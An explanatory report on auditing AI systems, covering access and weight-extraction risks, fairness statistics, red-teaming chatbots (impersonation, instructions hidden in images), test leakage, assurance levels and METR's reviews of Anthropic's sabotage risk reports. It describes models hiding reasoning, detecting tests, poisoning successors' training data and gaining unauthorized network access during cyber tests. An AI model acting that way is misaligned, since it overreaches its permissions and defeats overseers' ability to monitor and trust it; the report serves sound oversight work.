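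A bank's records contain customers' incomes and debts, and an AI developer's logs contain private conversations. European privacy law requires regulators to limit their access to what is necessary and proportionate. An auditor can usually measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice without knowing who the users are.

Theft of a model's weights could do the most damage, because nobody can get them back. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes 800 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive. An ordinary connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in less than two hours. A thief could then remove the model's safeguards.

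Even grey-box access can give something away. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the probabilities that OpenAI's public service returned to work out one layer of weights in two of its older models, for less than \$20. With access to activations, the calculation is even simpler. Much of a neural network consists of steps of the form

$$y = Wx,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are lists of activations and $W$ is a table of weights. If $x$ has 10,000 entries, anyone who sees $x$ and $y$ for 10,000 sufficiently different inputs can solve for the whole of $W$. A developer can't protect its weights simply by promising never to share the file.

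Some companies have used these concerns to argue against deep access in general. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better than direct access to source code for verifying an AI system's performance. Code alone reveals little about a trained model, but that is a reason to give auditors the weights and data as well. Casper and colleagues call Google's claim unsubstantiated.

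### Secure rooms and remote access

The simplest protection is a secure room at the company, with no internet connection and no way to copy files. Auditors can use almost any method there and ask the engineers for help. But they have to travel, they depend on the company's computers, and the company may be able to watch what they test. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments both to stop auditors from taking anything away and to stop the company from observing or influencing the tests. Charnock and colleagues note that such arrangements take staff time, and suggest that each company appoint one person to coordinate the work.

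With supervised remote access, the auditor sends instructions to the company's servers and gets back only the results. The server can record every request and limit how much data leaves. At one megabyte per second, copying an 800-gigabyte model would take more than nine days, long enough that someone would probably notice. The auditor can still compute gradients or fine-tune the model without having a copy of it. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access and admit that nobody has yet designed a system that is flexible, comprehensive and secure enough. They suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a company thinks a request would reveal too much.

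A related method protects personal data. The bank gives the auditor a mock version of its model and a file of imaginary customers. The auditor writes a program that compares approvals in Northfield and Southgate and tests it on the mock model and customers. The bank then runs the program on the real model and real customers and returns only the totals. This works well if the auditor trusts the bank to run the program honestly, which is a weakness because the bank is the one being audited.

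### Enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner can't look into. The bank could load its model into the enclave and the auditor could load the tests. Neither would see what the other had put in, and the chip would certify which program had run. Benchmarks of Nvidia's H100 chips suggest that this usually slows a language model by less than 10%. However, the technology is not easy to set up. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested such a system with OpenMined, a non-profit, but by January 2026 only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

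Cryptographic proofs require less trust but much more computing. A company first publishes a fingerprint of its model. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show an auditor that an output came from the model with that fingerprint, without revealing the weights. A bank that attached these proofs to its real decisions could not show the auditor one model and use another on its customers.

In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights. At 15 minutes each, proving the answers to 10,000 test questions one after another would take about 104 days. Even a method 10 times as fast would take more than 10 days, and frontier models are many times larger. An auditor could save most of that time by waiting until the company had given all 10,000 answers, then asking for proofs of 100 chosen at random. If the company had used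 a different model for 5% of the answers, the chance that the sample would include none of them is only about 0.6%, by the same arithmetic as for the bicycle maker's payments.

The proofs cover only the calculation. They could show that the bank's registered model turned down an applicant from Southgate, but the auditor would still have to read the analyst's memo to learn that the bank knew about an alternative.

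## How an auditor tests a machine learning system

A supermarket chain uses software to choose which job applicants to interview, and the staff union complains that the software is unfair to women. Even an auditor with full access can't test that complaint as it stands, because "unfair" can have several meanings, some of which conflict.

### Turning a worry into a criterion

Cen and Alur suggest writing the criterion as a formula whose value is zero or less when the system complies. To require that the software select men and women at similar rates, the auditor could use

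$$g = |\text{men's selection rate} - \text{women's selection rate}| - \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate. If $\eta$ is five percentage points and the software selects 30% of men and 22% of women, $g$ is three points and the software fails.

A different criterion is that similar people should get similar scores. To apply it, the auditor needs a way to measure how similar two applicants are, and has to decide, for example, whether a year at home with a baby makes someone a different kind of applicant.

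Software can meet one of these criteria and fail the other. If the women who apply have less experience of shop work on average, software that scores only experience treats similar people alike but selects fewer women. The chain could equalize the rates by adding a few women at random, but then two women with the same experience could get different results. No statistical test can show which criterion is right. Sometimes the law specifies one, as New York's does with its impact ratio. Otherwise the auditor has to choose one and defend the choice.

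An auditor should choose a definition of fairness before seeing the results, because an auditor who tries 20 definitions afterward can probably find one that the software passes. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which researchers write down their questions, measures and standard of success in advance. They also want auditors to be free to widen an audit when they find something unexpected. Widening an audit departs from the plan, but an auditor can follow both recommendations by reporting the planned tests separately and checking any unexpected finding on fresh data.

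### Fixing the system and choosing the sample

The auditor next records exactly what is being tested. For the supermarket, that means the model version, the cut-off score for an interview and the form that applicants fill in. For a language model, it also includes the standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as part of the system. Cen and Alur note that New York's rules don't specify whether a bias audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. If the software selects women at 90% of the men's rate, and store managers then hire the women they interview at 85% of the men's rate, both figures are above four-fifths. But women's overall chance of getting a job is only $0.9 \times 0.85 \approx 77\%$ of men's.

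Under New York's rules, auditors should use records of real applicants if there are enough of them. These records show how the tool treats the people who apply, but many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the rules forbid auditors from guessing. If 5,000 people apply and only 400 state their sex, the auditor can compare the sexes using only those 400, who may differ from the rest. Employers may also leave some periods out of the data as long as they disclose it. They have less room to pick favorable months if the auditor can get the whole year's records and draw the sample at random.

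Made-up applications let the auditor test cases that rarely occur. Cen and Alur mention that auditors can find problems with fewer tests if they choose each test based on earlier results. If the software marks down applicants for a two-year gap in employment, for instance, the auditor can try gaps of one year and three years next. But a sample chosen this way is full of difficult cases, so its failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate among ordinary applicants.

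### A fairness test with 400 applicants

In the auditor's sample, the software selected 60 of 200 men and 44 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the impact ratio is $0.22/0.30 \approx 0.73$, which is below the four-fifths guideline.

The gap could still be due to chance. If the software selects men and women at the same underlying rate, the best estimate of that rate is 104 out of 400, or 26%. The usual size of a chance gap between two groups of 200, called the standard error, is then

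$$\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.74 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{200} + \tfrac{1}{200}\right)} \approx 0.044.$$

Dividing the observed gap by this number gives

$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.22}{0.044} \approx 1.8.$$

By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if $z$ is at least 1.96 in either direction, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. Chance produces a gap as large as this one about 7% of the time, so the result is not quite significant.

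The auditor can conclude that the ratio in this sample is below the guideline and that the data are too thin to rule out chance, but not that the software is fair. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.52 to 1.03, so the software might select women at about half the men's rate or at a slightly higher rate than men. Even if the true rates were 30% and 22%, a sample of this size would produce a significant result only about 45% of the time, so the auditor should get more data.

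With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the software selects 600 of 2,000 men and 440 of 2,000 women. The ratio is still 0.73, but $z$ is now about 5.8. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 million samples, so the auditor can conclude that the software really selects women at a lower rate.

The auditor still can't be quite sure that the true ratio is below 0.8, because the confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 0.82. The $z$ of 5.8 tests only whether there is a gap, not whether the gap is bigger than the guideline allows. In a very large sample, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. With 200,000 people in each group and selection rates of 26% and 25.5%, $z$ is 3.6 although the ratio is 0.98. An auditor therefore needs to report both the size of the gap and its uncertainty.

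By October 2026, the plan to rescind the federal guidelines behind the 0.8 benchmark had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In June a lawyer told SHRM, an association of human resources managers, that private plaintiffs could still sue over unequal results, so employers still have a reason to measure them.

### Who has to prove what

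So far the auditor has presumed that the software treats the sexes equally unless the data show otherwise. The law could instead require the software company to prove that the true ratio is above 0.8. Suppose the software had selected 52 of 200 men and 52 of 200 women. The ratio in the sample would be 1, but the auditor could be 95% confident only that the true ratio was at least about 0.76, so the company would fail. With 520 of 2,000 selected in each group, that lower limit would be about 0.92 and the company would pass.

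A company's willingness to share data therefore depends on who has to prove what. New York's demand for "statistically significant" data creates a related problem because, as Cen and Alur point out, a significance test can reject a presumption but can't confirm it. If auditors presume that a tool complies and must collect data until the result is significant, the auditor of a fair tool would have to continue until chance produced a false alarm.

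False alarms also become more likely as the auditor makes more comparisons, and New York's rule requires many. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm from a completely fair tool is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by 20, which raises the required $z$ from 1.96 to about 3. The supermarket's gap among 4,000 applicants would still easily be significant. But a real gap that affects a small group, such as Native American women, would be even harder to detect. Cen and Alur warn that repeating an audit every year causes the same problem as running many tests at once, and that reusing old data makes it worse.

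### Looking for the cause

Even a highly significant gap doesn't show why the software selects fewer women. The auditor might find that some of the 400 applicants in the sample wanted one job and the rest wanted another.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 8 of 20 |
| Checkout | 20 of 100 | 36 of 180 |
| Both jobs | 60 of 200 | 44 of 200 |

For warehouse jobs, the software selected 40% of the men and 40% of the women. For checkout jobs, it selected 20% of each. The whole gap comes from women applying mostly for checkout jobs, which are more competitive. The software passes if the criterion compares men and women who applied for the same job, and fails if it compares all male applicants with all female applicants, which is another reason to choose the criterion in advance. The chain might also want to find out why so few women apply for warehouse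 jobs.

If the gap had remained within each job, the auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail, as with the bank's postcodes, and might find that the software penalizes people who can't work at night. That penalty may be reasonable in a store open all night but unreasonable in one that closes at six. According to the National Law Review, the federal guidelines tell employers how to show that a hiring test with unequal results is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An auditor can therefore find both a real gap and a legally acceptable reason for it.

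A test of selection rates doesn't show the company how to fix the software, and it can't show whether the software made a mistake about a particular woman.

### Letting the company correct mistakes

Before finishing, the auditor shows the company a draft so that it can correct factual errors. The chain might reply that 10 of the 60 selected men were dummy accounts that its engineers had created to test the website. Without them, the software selected 50 of 190 men, or about 26%, and the ratio rises from 0.73, which is below the guideline, to 0.84, which is above it.

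The auditor should ask for evidence that the accounts were fake. The auditor should also look for dummy accounts among the women and the rejected men, because the company has little reason to point out errors that made it look better. Brundage and colleagues suggest recording the company's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final record along with how the auditor dealt with them. If the two sides can't agree, they could go to arbitration, as long as that doesn't delay the audit too long.

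The auditor then compares the corrected result with the original criterion and states a conclusion. The notes should record the version, dates, sample, calculations and reasons for any judgment calls, so that another auditor can repeat the work. They should also cover what the auditor left out. The team that examined pymetrics, for instance, limited its audit to one of the company's products.

### Failures too rare to see

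A pharmacy chain claims that its chatbot, which answers customers' questions about medicines, recommends a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers. An auditor tests the chatbot and sees no dangerous answers. How many tests must the auditor run for this result to support the claim?

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor looks for the highest value of $p$ that would still give a 5% chance of such a clean result:

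$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To support the pharmacy's claim, the auditor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one of those 30,000 answers were dangerous, the auditor could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300. Supporting the claim would then take about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures.

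A pharmacist who took two minutes to check each answer would need 1,000 hours to check 30,000 of them. Auditors may therefore check the answers with software, often another language model. If that software misses half of the dangerous answers, finding none in $n$ trials means only that the true rate is below $6/n$, and the auditor needs 60,000 trials instead of 30,000 to establish the same limit. The auditor can estimate how many the software misses by including some answers that a pharmacist already knows to be dangerous.

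Meeting the claim might not be good enough either. If the chatbot gives a million answers a week, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 dangerous recommendations every week.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. An auditor who writes 100 questions and rewords each of them 300 times has 30,000 questions, but the chatbot may respond to every version of a question the same way. In the worst case, the test amounts to only 100 independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 3%.

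The failure rate can also change because customers ask different questions. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in every 500 questions about babies and never otherwise. If 1% of questions are about babies, the overall rate is 1 in 50,000, well within the claim. If the pharmacy then advertises to new parents and the share of such questions rises to 20%, the failure rate rises to 1 in 2,500, although nobody has changed the chatbot.

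The rule doesn't apply when someone is trying to cause the failure, so a low failure rate among ordinary customers is little evidence that the system is safe from deliberate misuse. If one message in a billion would make the chatbot reveal another customer's prescriptions, a random sample of 30,000 messages would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker doesn't choose messages at random, and can keep searching until one works, then reuse it and post it online for others.

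### What auditors can borrow from accountants

Sampling, which accountants use to check payments, also works well for past decisions because the supermarket's records contain a fixed number of them. An auditor can draw 200 decisions at random from last year's 50,000 and estimate how many of the 50,000 contained an error.

Auditors can also use accountants' tests of internal controls, because those tests examine what people do. The auditor can check who approved the chatbot's updates, much as an accountant checks for second signatures. The auditor should also ask what the approver looked at, since a signature on an untested update doesn't protect anyone.

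A third technique is to trace records in both directions. At the supermarket, the auditor could start with 50 rejection emails and work back to the scores, the version of the model and the original applications. This would reveal decisions that lack supporting records, such as a rejection without a score. Following 50 applications forward would reveal any that disappeared, perhaps because the software couldn't read a two-column résumé. Neither direction would reliably catch both problems. The technique depends on good records, and Verma and colleagues list poor system logs among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

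An auditor of algorithms has no ledger to reconcile. An accountant can compare a company's cash records with its bank statement, and if they differ by \$900, something is wrong, even if nobody yet knows what. Double-entry bookkeeping provides another check, because every transaction appears in two accounts and the totals must match. A chatbot's logs cover only the messages people have already sent. Nobody has a complete list of what it would reply to every possible message, and there is no total for the replies to add up to.

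This also limits what the auditor can infer from errors. An accountant who finds \$2,000 of errors in a random tenth of the payments, by value, can estimate that the full set contains \$20,000 of errors and judge whether that is material. An auditor who finds two dangerous answers from a chatbot can estimate how often similar questions will produce more, but not how the chatbot will answer kinds of questions nobody has tried.

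Mökander divides AI audits into technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs, and process-oriented audits, which examine how a company manages quality, and argues that a good audit needs both. Accountants' methods are most useful for examining how a company manages quality, but auditors have to rely more on experiments to test a system's outputs.

### Testing for misuse

Penetration testing is a better model than accounting for finding out whether people can misuse a system. A company gives the testers written permission to break into its computers, because the work could otherwise be a crime. The two sides agree on which systems the testers may attack, when, and what they mustn't touch. The testers look for a weakness, exploit it to prove that it matters, and see how much more access it gives them. They then write down the steps so that the company can repeat the attack,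 and they test again after the company makes repairs.

With the pharmacy's permission, testers could try to get the chatbot to reveal a customer's prescriptions. They might claim to be a doctor, hide instructions in a photo of a medicine bottle, or ask for the information in small pieces that look harmless. A single success proves that the weakness exists, even after many failed attempts.

A failed attempt to break in proves much less than a successful one, because a better team might have succeeded. The audit report should therefore describe how hard the testers tried. "Three experienced testers spent two weeks and obtained no prescriptions" is more useful than "the chatbot is secure", because readers can compare the testers with the attackers they expect. A pharmacy worried about curious neighbors may find the result more reassuring than one worried about a criminal gang.

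Two teams working separately can give a rough idea of what remains. If one finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six are the same, then the second team found half of what the first team found. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, there are about

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

altogether. The teams have found 16 different ones, which leaves about four. The true number is probably higher, since a weakness that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other too.

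Brundage and colleagues recommend testing safeguards against strong attacks, not just ordinary use or weak attacks. They also want auditors to keep doing loosely structured red-teaming, because a fixed list of attacks will miss new ones. They list penetration-testing firms among the organizations that could audit frontier developers.

Repairs are harder to check in a language model than in ordinary software. A programmer who closes a security hole can often point to the faulty line of code and explain why the attack no longer works. A developer who trains a chatbot to resist a user posing as a doctor may find that it still gives in to one posing as a nurse. The second round of tests should therefore include variations on the original attack. It should also include ordinary questions, because the extra training may have taught the chatbot to refuse customers who need help.

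Misuse tests don't replace tests of normal use. A chatbot that keeps every prescription secret can still give an honest customer the wrong dose.

### Whether a test measures what it names

The pharmacy might support its claim that the chatbot gives safe advice by reporting that it scored 95% on a licensing exam for pharmacists. But the exam measures knowledge of medicines, which is only part of giving safe advice. Exam questions usually contain all the facts needed to answer them. Real customers often forget to mention their other medicines, and a safe chatbot would ask about them.

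A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. To check whether an exam measures how safe chatbots' advice is, an auditor can have pharmacists judge a sample of real conversations. If chatbots with higher exam scores don't give safer advice in those conversations, the auditor shouldn't use the exam as evidence of safety. Fairness tests can also lack construct validity, as Eightfold's did when it used invented names to stand in for race.

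A test also needs ecological validity, which means that its conditions resemble real use. If the auditor types short, correctly spelled questions but customers write long, worried messages, the results may differ even when both ask about the same subject.

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may only mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. If a model can complete a step in making a poison in 10% of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but someone who can recognize a correct answer and tries 20 times has a $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$ chance of getting one. Auditors should therefore give the model several attempts and the tools that a determined user would have.

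High scores can mislead when the test questions have leaked into the model's training data. The developer need not have cheated, because someone may have posted the questions on a website that the developer later copied. The auditor can check by writing new questions of the same difficulty. Say that a model gets 90% of the old questions right and 70% of the new ones. If it answers every leaked question correctly and 70% of the others, then the leaked share $s$ satisfies

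$$s + 0.7(1-s) = 0.9,$$

so about two-thirds of the old questions had leaked.

Brundage and colleagues suggest hiding "canary" data in the test material. This could be a long string of random characters, which a model is very unlikely to complete unless it has trained on the file. A model's failure to complete the string doesn't prove that the questions are still secret, because someone may have copied them without it. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's questions without permission.

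Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so good behavior in a test doesn't guarantee good behavior in use.

### Testing the whole system

Parts of a system can each work correctly and still produce errors when combined. The pharmacy's customer database might store a child's weight in pounds, while the program that calculates doses expects kilograms. A child who weighs 44 pounds would then get the dose for one who weighs 44 kilograms, which is 2.2 times the correct dose. An auditor who tests only the dose program will miss this error, but will probably find it by entering an imaginary child into the database and checking the dose that the program calculates.

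Aircraft makers have used system integration audits, which examine how parts work together, since the 1960s. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, published in August 2026, looked for similar audits of AI. Its three authors gathered 4,259 documents, mostly by searching academic databases, and kept the 58 that dealt with audits of AI systems beyond the model itself.

Of these 58, 38 were only proposals, and just 26 used the word "auditor". The review concludes that most did not have an independent auditor, though it doesn't count how many did, and nearly 75% took an internal approach. This is partly because outsiders often can't see all the parts of a system, as a company's own staff usually can.

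Many of the audits still concentrated on the model. Technical performance was the most common subject, and 69% assessed it. Only six documents assessed compatibility, including whether one part can read what another sends, as in the example of pounds and kilograms. Five assessed whether a process had all the parts it needed, and four assessed whether someone had clear authority over the system's decisions. One study claimed to audit systems for recognizing skin cancer but measured only how well the models classified pictures. It did not measure whether doctors notice the warning or whether the picture reaches the right patient's file.

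The review may understate how developed auditing practice is. Consulting firms rarely publish their work for clients, and the database searches ended in November 2024, so the review leaves out nearly two years of work in a fast-moving field.

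## How much confidence an audit gives and how long it lasts

Suppose two auditors examine the pharmacy's chatbot, and both report finding no dangerous advice. One spent an afternoon reading the pharmacy's own test results, while the other spent three months running new tests and interviewing staff. Readers who see only the conclusion can't tell which auditor to trust more. Accountants have standard terms for this difference.

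### What accountants promise

Accountants give two main levels of assurance. To give *reasonable assurance* on the bicycle maker's accounts, an auditor counts the stock, writes to the bank and samples payments until there is little risk of having missed a material error. The auditor can then state that the accounts are fairly presented. To give *limited assurance*, an accountant does what is usually called a review rather than an audit, mostly questioning the managers and looking for figures that don't fit together. The accountant then concludes only that nothing came to the accountant's attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong.

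An audit's verdict is separate from the auditor's confidence in it. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit of a frontier developer could in principle give high assurance that its safeguards are very poor. Accountants call a clean opinion *unqualified*, one that makes an exception for a particular problem *qualified*, and one that finds the accounts misleading *adverse*. An auditor with too little evidence *disclaims* an opinion.

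Accountants call the difference between the assurance a clean opinion gives and the guarantee against fraud that many people take it for the *expectation gap*. It tends to get attention after scandals such as Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 because €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. Its auditor had approved the accounts for years. Explaining audits better would close only part of the gap, because auditors sometimes fail to meet their own standards as well as the public's. A German regulator later found that Wirecard's auditor had breached its professional duties.

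A simple calculation shows why the level of assurance matters. Suppose that 30% of developers have a serious flaw in their safeguards, and that a quick audit finds 40% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a developer with a clean report has the flaw anyway is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7} \approx 0.20.$$

A clean report from a thorough audit that finds 80% of flaws would lower the chance that the system is flawed to about 8%. But if developers hide their flaws and a quick audit finds only 5% of the hidden ones, the chance after a clean report is still 29%, so readers have learned almost nothing from it.

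### Four levels for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels follow the same logic. Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and sloppy work but would probably miss fraud. The two higher levels are meant to deal with a company that is trying to deceive its auditor.

| Level | Scope and length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Deception the audit could rule out |
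|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, typically for a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions, reasoning text, a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | None |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months | Grey-box access, safety documents, decision records, staff in several departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Selective reporting of good test results, but not sophisticated fraud |
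| AAL-3, high | The whole company, for several years | White-box access to all models, and any record, decision or employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Even fairly small secret training runs, but not completely new tricks |

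After an AAL-1 audit, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could account for the company's computing power and conclude that the company had done no large training runs in secret. AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, is meant to convince readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as the American and Chinese governments if they ever agreed on joint safety standards.

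The higher levels also guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an audit is right about the thing it examined but misleading about the company. An auditor might correctly find that a developer's public chatbot is well controlled, while the developer's own engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Or the public product might be secure while the weights are stored on a poorly protected server. An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss both problems.

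Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost \$300,000 to \$600,000, an AAL-2 audit \$1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They propose AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general and want the leading developers to aim for AAL-2 in the near term. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

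They also admit that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some other fields' standards. An accountant would more likely call it a review. Calling it an audit risks a new expectation gap, because readers may assume that the auditor checked much more than the company's own account of itself.

### METR's first review of a risk report

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would help cause a catastrophe by acting on goals nobody had intended. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. They relied on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable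 dangerous goals.

METR staff spent about 10 weeks checking this argument for their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). They read the unredacted report, a critical review by another team at Anthropic, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model was below one of its danger thresholds. They also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that it had not trained the model to conceal an ability.

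One item concerned the reasoning the model writes before answering. If a developer penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up. Anthropic first indicated that it had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. A company's statements can evidently be wrong without dishonesty, and a follow-up question can be enough to reveal the error.

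METR also wanted to verify the checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had done only one such interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing used for its models had grown.

METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with Anthropic, mainly about hidden reasoning. METR thought that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing anything incriminating, and might recognize a test without mentioning it. Good behavior in Anthropic's tests would then be weaker evidence than the company believed. METR still thought this was unlikely to lead to serious sabotage, largely because the model wasn't very capable. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. After both sides made revisions, three significant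 and nine minor ones remained.

Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information before publication, but made no changes. At Anthropic's request, METR also commented on Anthropic's own redactions and found them reasonable.

Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. It fits their description quite well, because METR examined particular models for a limited time, saw some private material and relied heavily on what the company told it. Three of their co-authors worked at METR, so the classification was not independent of METR. But according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The 2025 review does meet this report's definition of an audit, because METR systematically compared a stated claim with evidence and reported a conclusion.

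### The reviews that followed

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though this time it had two major disagreements with the argument. It thought that Anthropic had not properly examined whether the model could detect when it was being tested, and that a small survey of employees was poor evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. METR also marked its agreement as "uncertain" for Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests.

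METR (2026) acknowledged in March that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record was reasonable evidence, but an auditor can't have it before a model's release, when the company most needs the audit's conclusion.

In May, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's risk reporting, which covered whether its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. If METR had relied on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion. Similarly, an accountant might find that a company's reported profit is about right even though its records don't prove it. Readers need both findings, because a company that reaches the right answer with a poor method may get the next one wrong.

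Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it didn't remove anything. This review came a year after the first one and was shallower, so the levels an auditor reaches don't automatically rise with time.

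METR's assessment that autumn of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research went much deeper. Its length and its access to staff and internal figures resembled those of AI Assurance Level 2 (AAL-2), but the access had limits, and METR studied one question rather than the company's practices as a whole. Each level combines time, access and scope, so an assessment can match one level in some respects and another in others.

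*Review of the CB risk determination*, posted on LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably falls below the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological risk. But the reviewers warn that evaluation at this depth is likely to be insufficient for more powerful models. The same audit work may therefore give adequate assurance about one model but too little about its successor.

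### Why findings expire

An audit finding can go out of date if the model, the software around it, or the way people use the model changes.

Developers often replace their models. METR notes in a footnote to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the conclusions cover Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so don't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that already existed when METR published the review. Anthropic's next risk report described the company as of July 15, 2026, and METR published its two reviews of that report 97 and 113 days after that date. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.

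Auditors can sometimes extend a finding to similar models. In its 2025 report, Anthropic specified which future models its argument would cover, and METR agreed that the argument could be extended to them. Anthropic also considered Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 similar enough to compare, but METR doubted that Opus 4.5's good behavior was strong evidence about Opus 4.6, because the changes in training were too large.

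The software around a model can change while its weights stay the same, and a fingerprint of the weights would not detect the change. If the pharmacy lets its chatbot place orders as well as answer questions, a mistake that used to produce bad advice can now send someone the wrong medicine. Companies also adjust filters, add search tools and change which of several models handles a request.

A change in use can undermine a finding even if the company has changed nothing. METR pointed out that the case for Opus 4.6 depended partly on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale. If another developer started doing so with weaker safeguards, the model would have more opportunities for sabotage than METR had considered.

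Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list the conditions on which their conclusions depend, such as the model version, its safety settings and how people can access it. If one of these changes materially, the audit certificate should be flagged or downgraded until someone has checked whether the conclusions still hold. There is no agreed definition of a material change yet. If every small update suspended the certificate, it would hardly ever be valid, but if companies could decide for themselves which changes count, they might call a major change small.

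### Annual, triggered and continuous audits

Illinois will require an audit every year. Suppose a developer releases a new model in January, April, July and October, each replacing the one before, and its auditor tests the January model. The auditor finishes in April, just as the company withdraws that model. The company then releases and replaces the other three models without anyone outside it testing them.

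An annual audit is better suited to things that change slowly. An auditor can check whether the safety committee saw the test results for all four release decisions. If the committee skipped a step in April, the auditor would discover it the following January, too late to stop that release but soon enough to fix the procedure.

Reviewing every release would cover all four models. Brundage and colleagues' estimates imply that four AAL-1 audits would cost between \$1.2 million and \$2.4 million a year, more than the \$1 million at which they think AAL-2 audits start. The findings would be more timely but less deep, and an auditor who spent all year on quick tests might never learn how the company works.

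Reviews triggered by an incident depend on somebody noticing it. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August found a fourth case in transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

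The fourth case dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In March, METR was reassured by weeks of public use without a major incident, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew about this case at the time. It happened in a test rather than in public use, and METR's conclusion about catastrophic risk may well still be right. But a lack of known incidents is reassuring only to the extent that people have searched thoroughly for them. The case is also a good argument for outside reviews, since Anthropic found it only because it had to prepare material for someone else.

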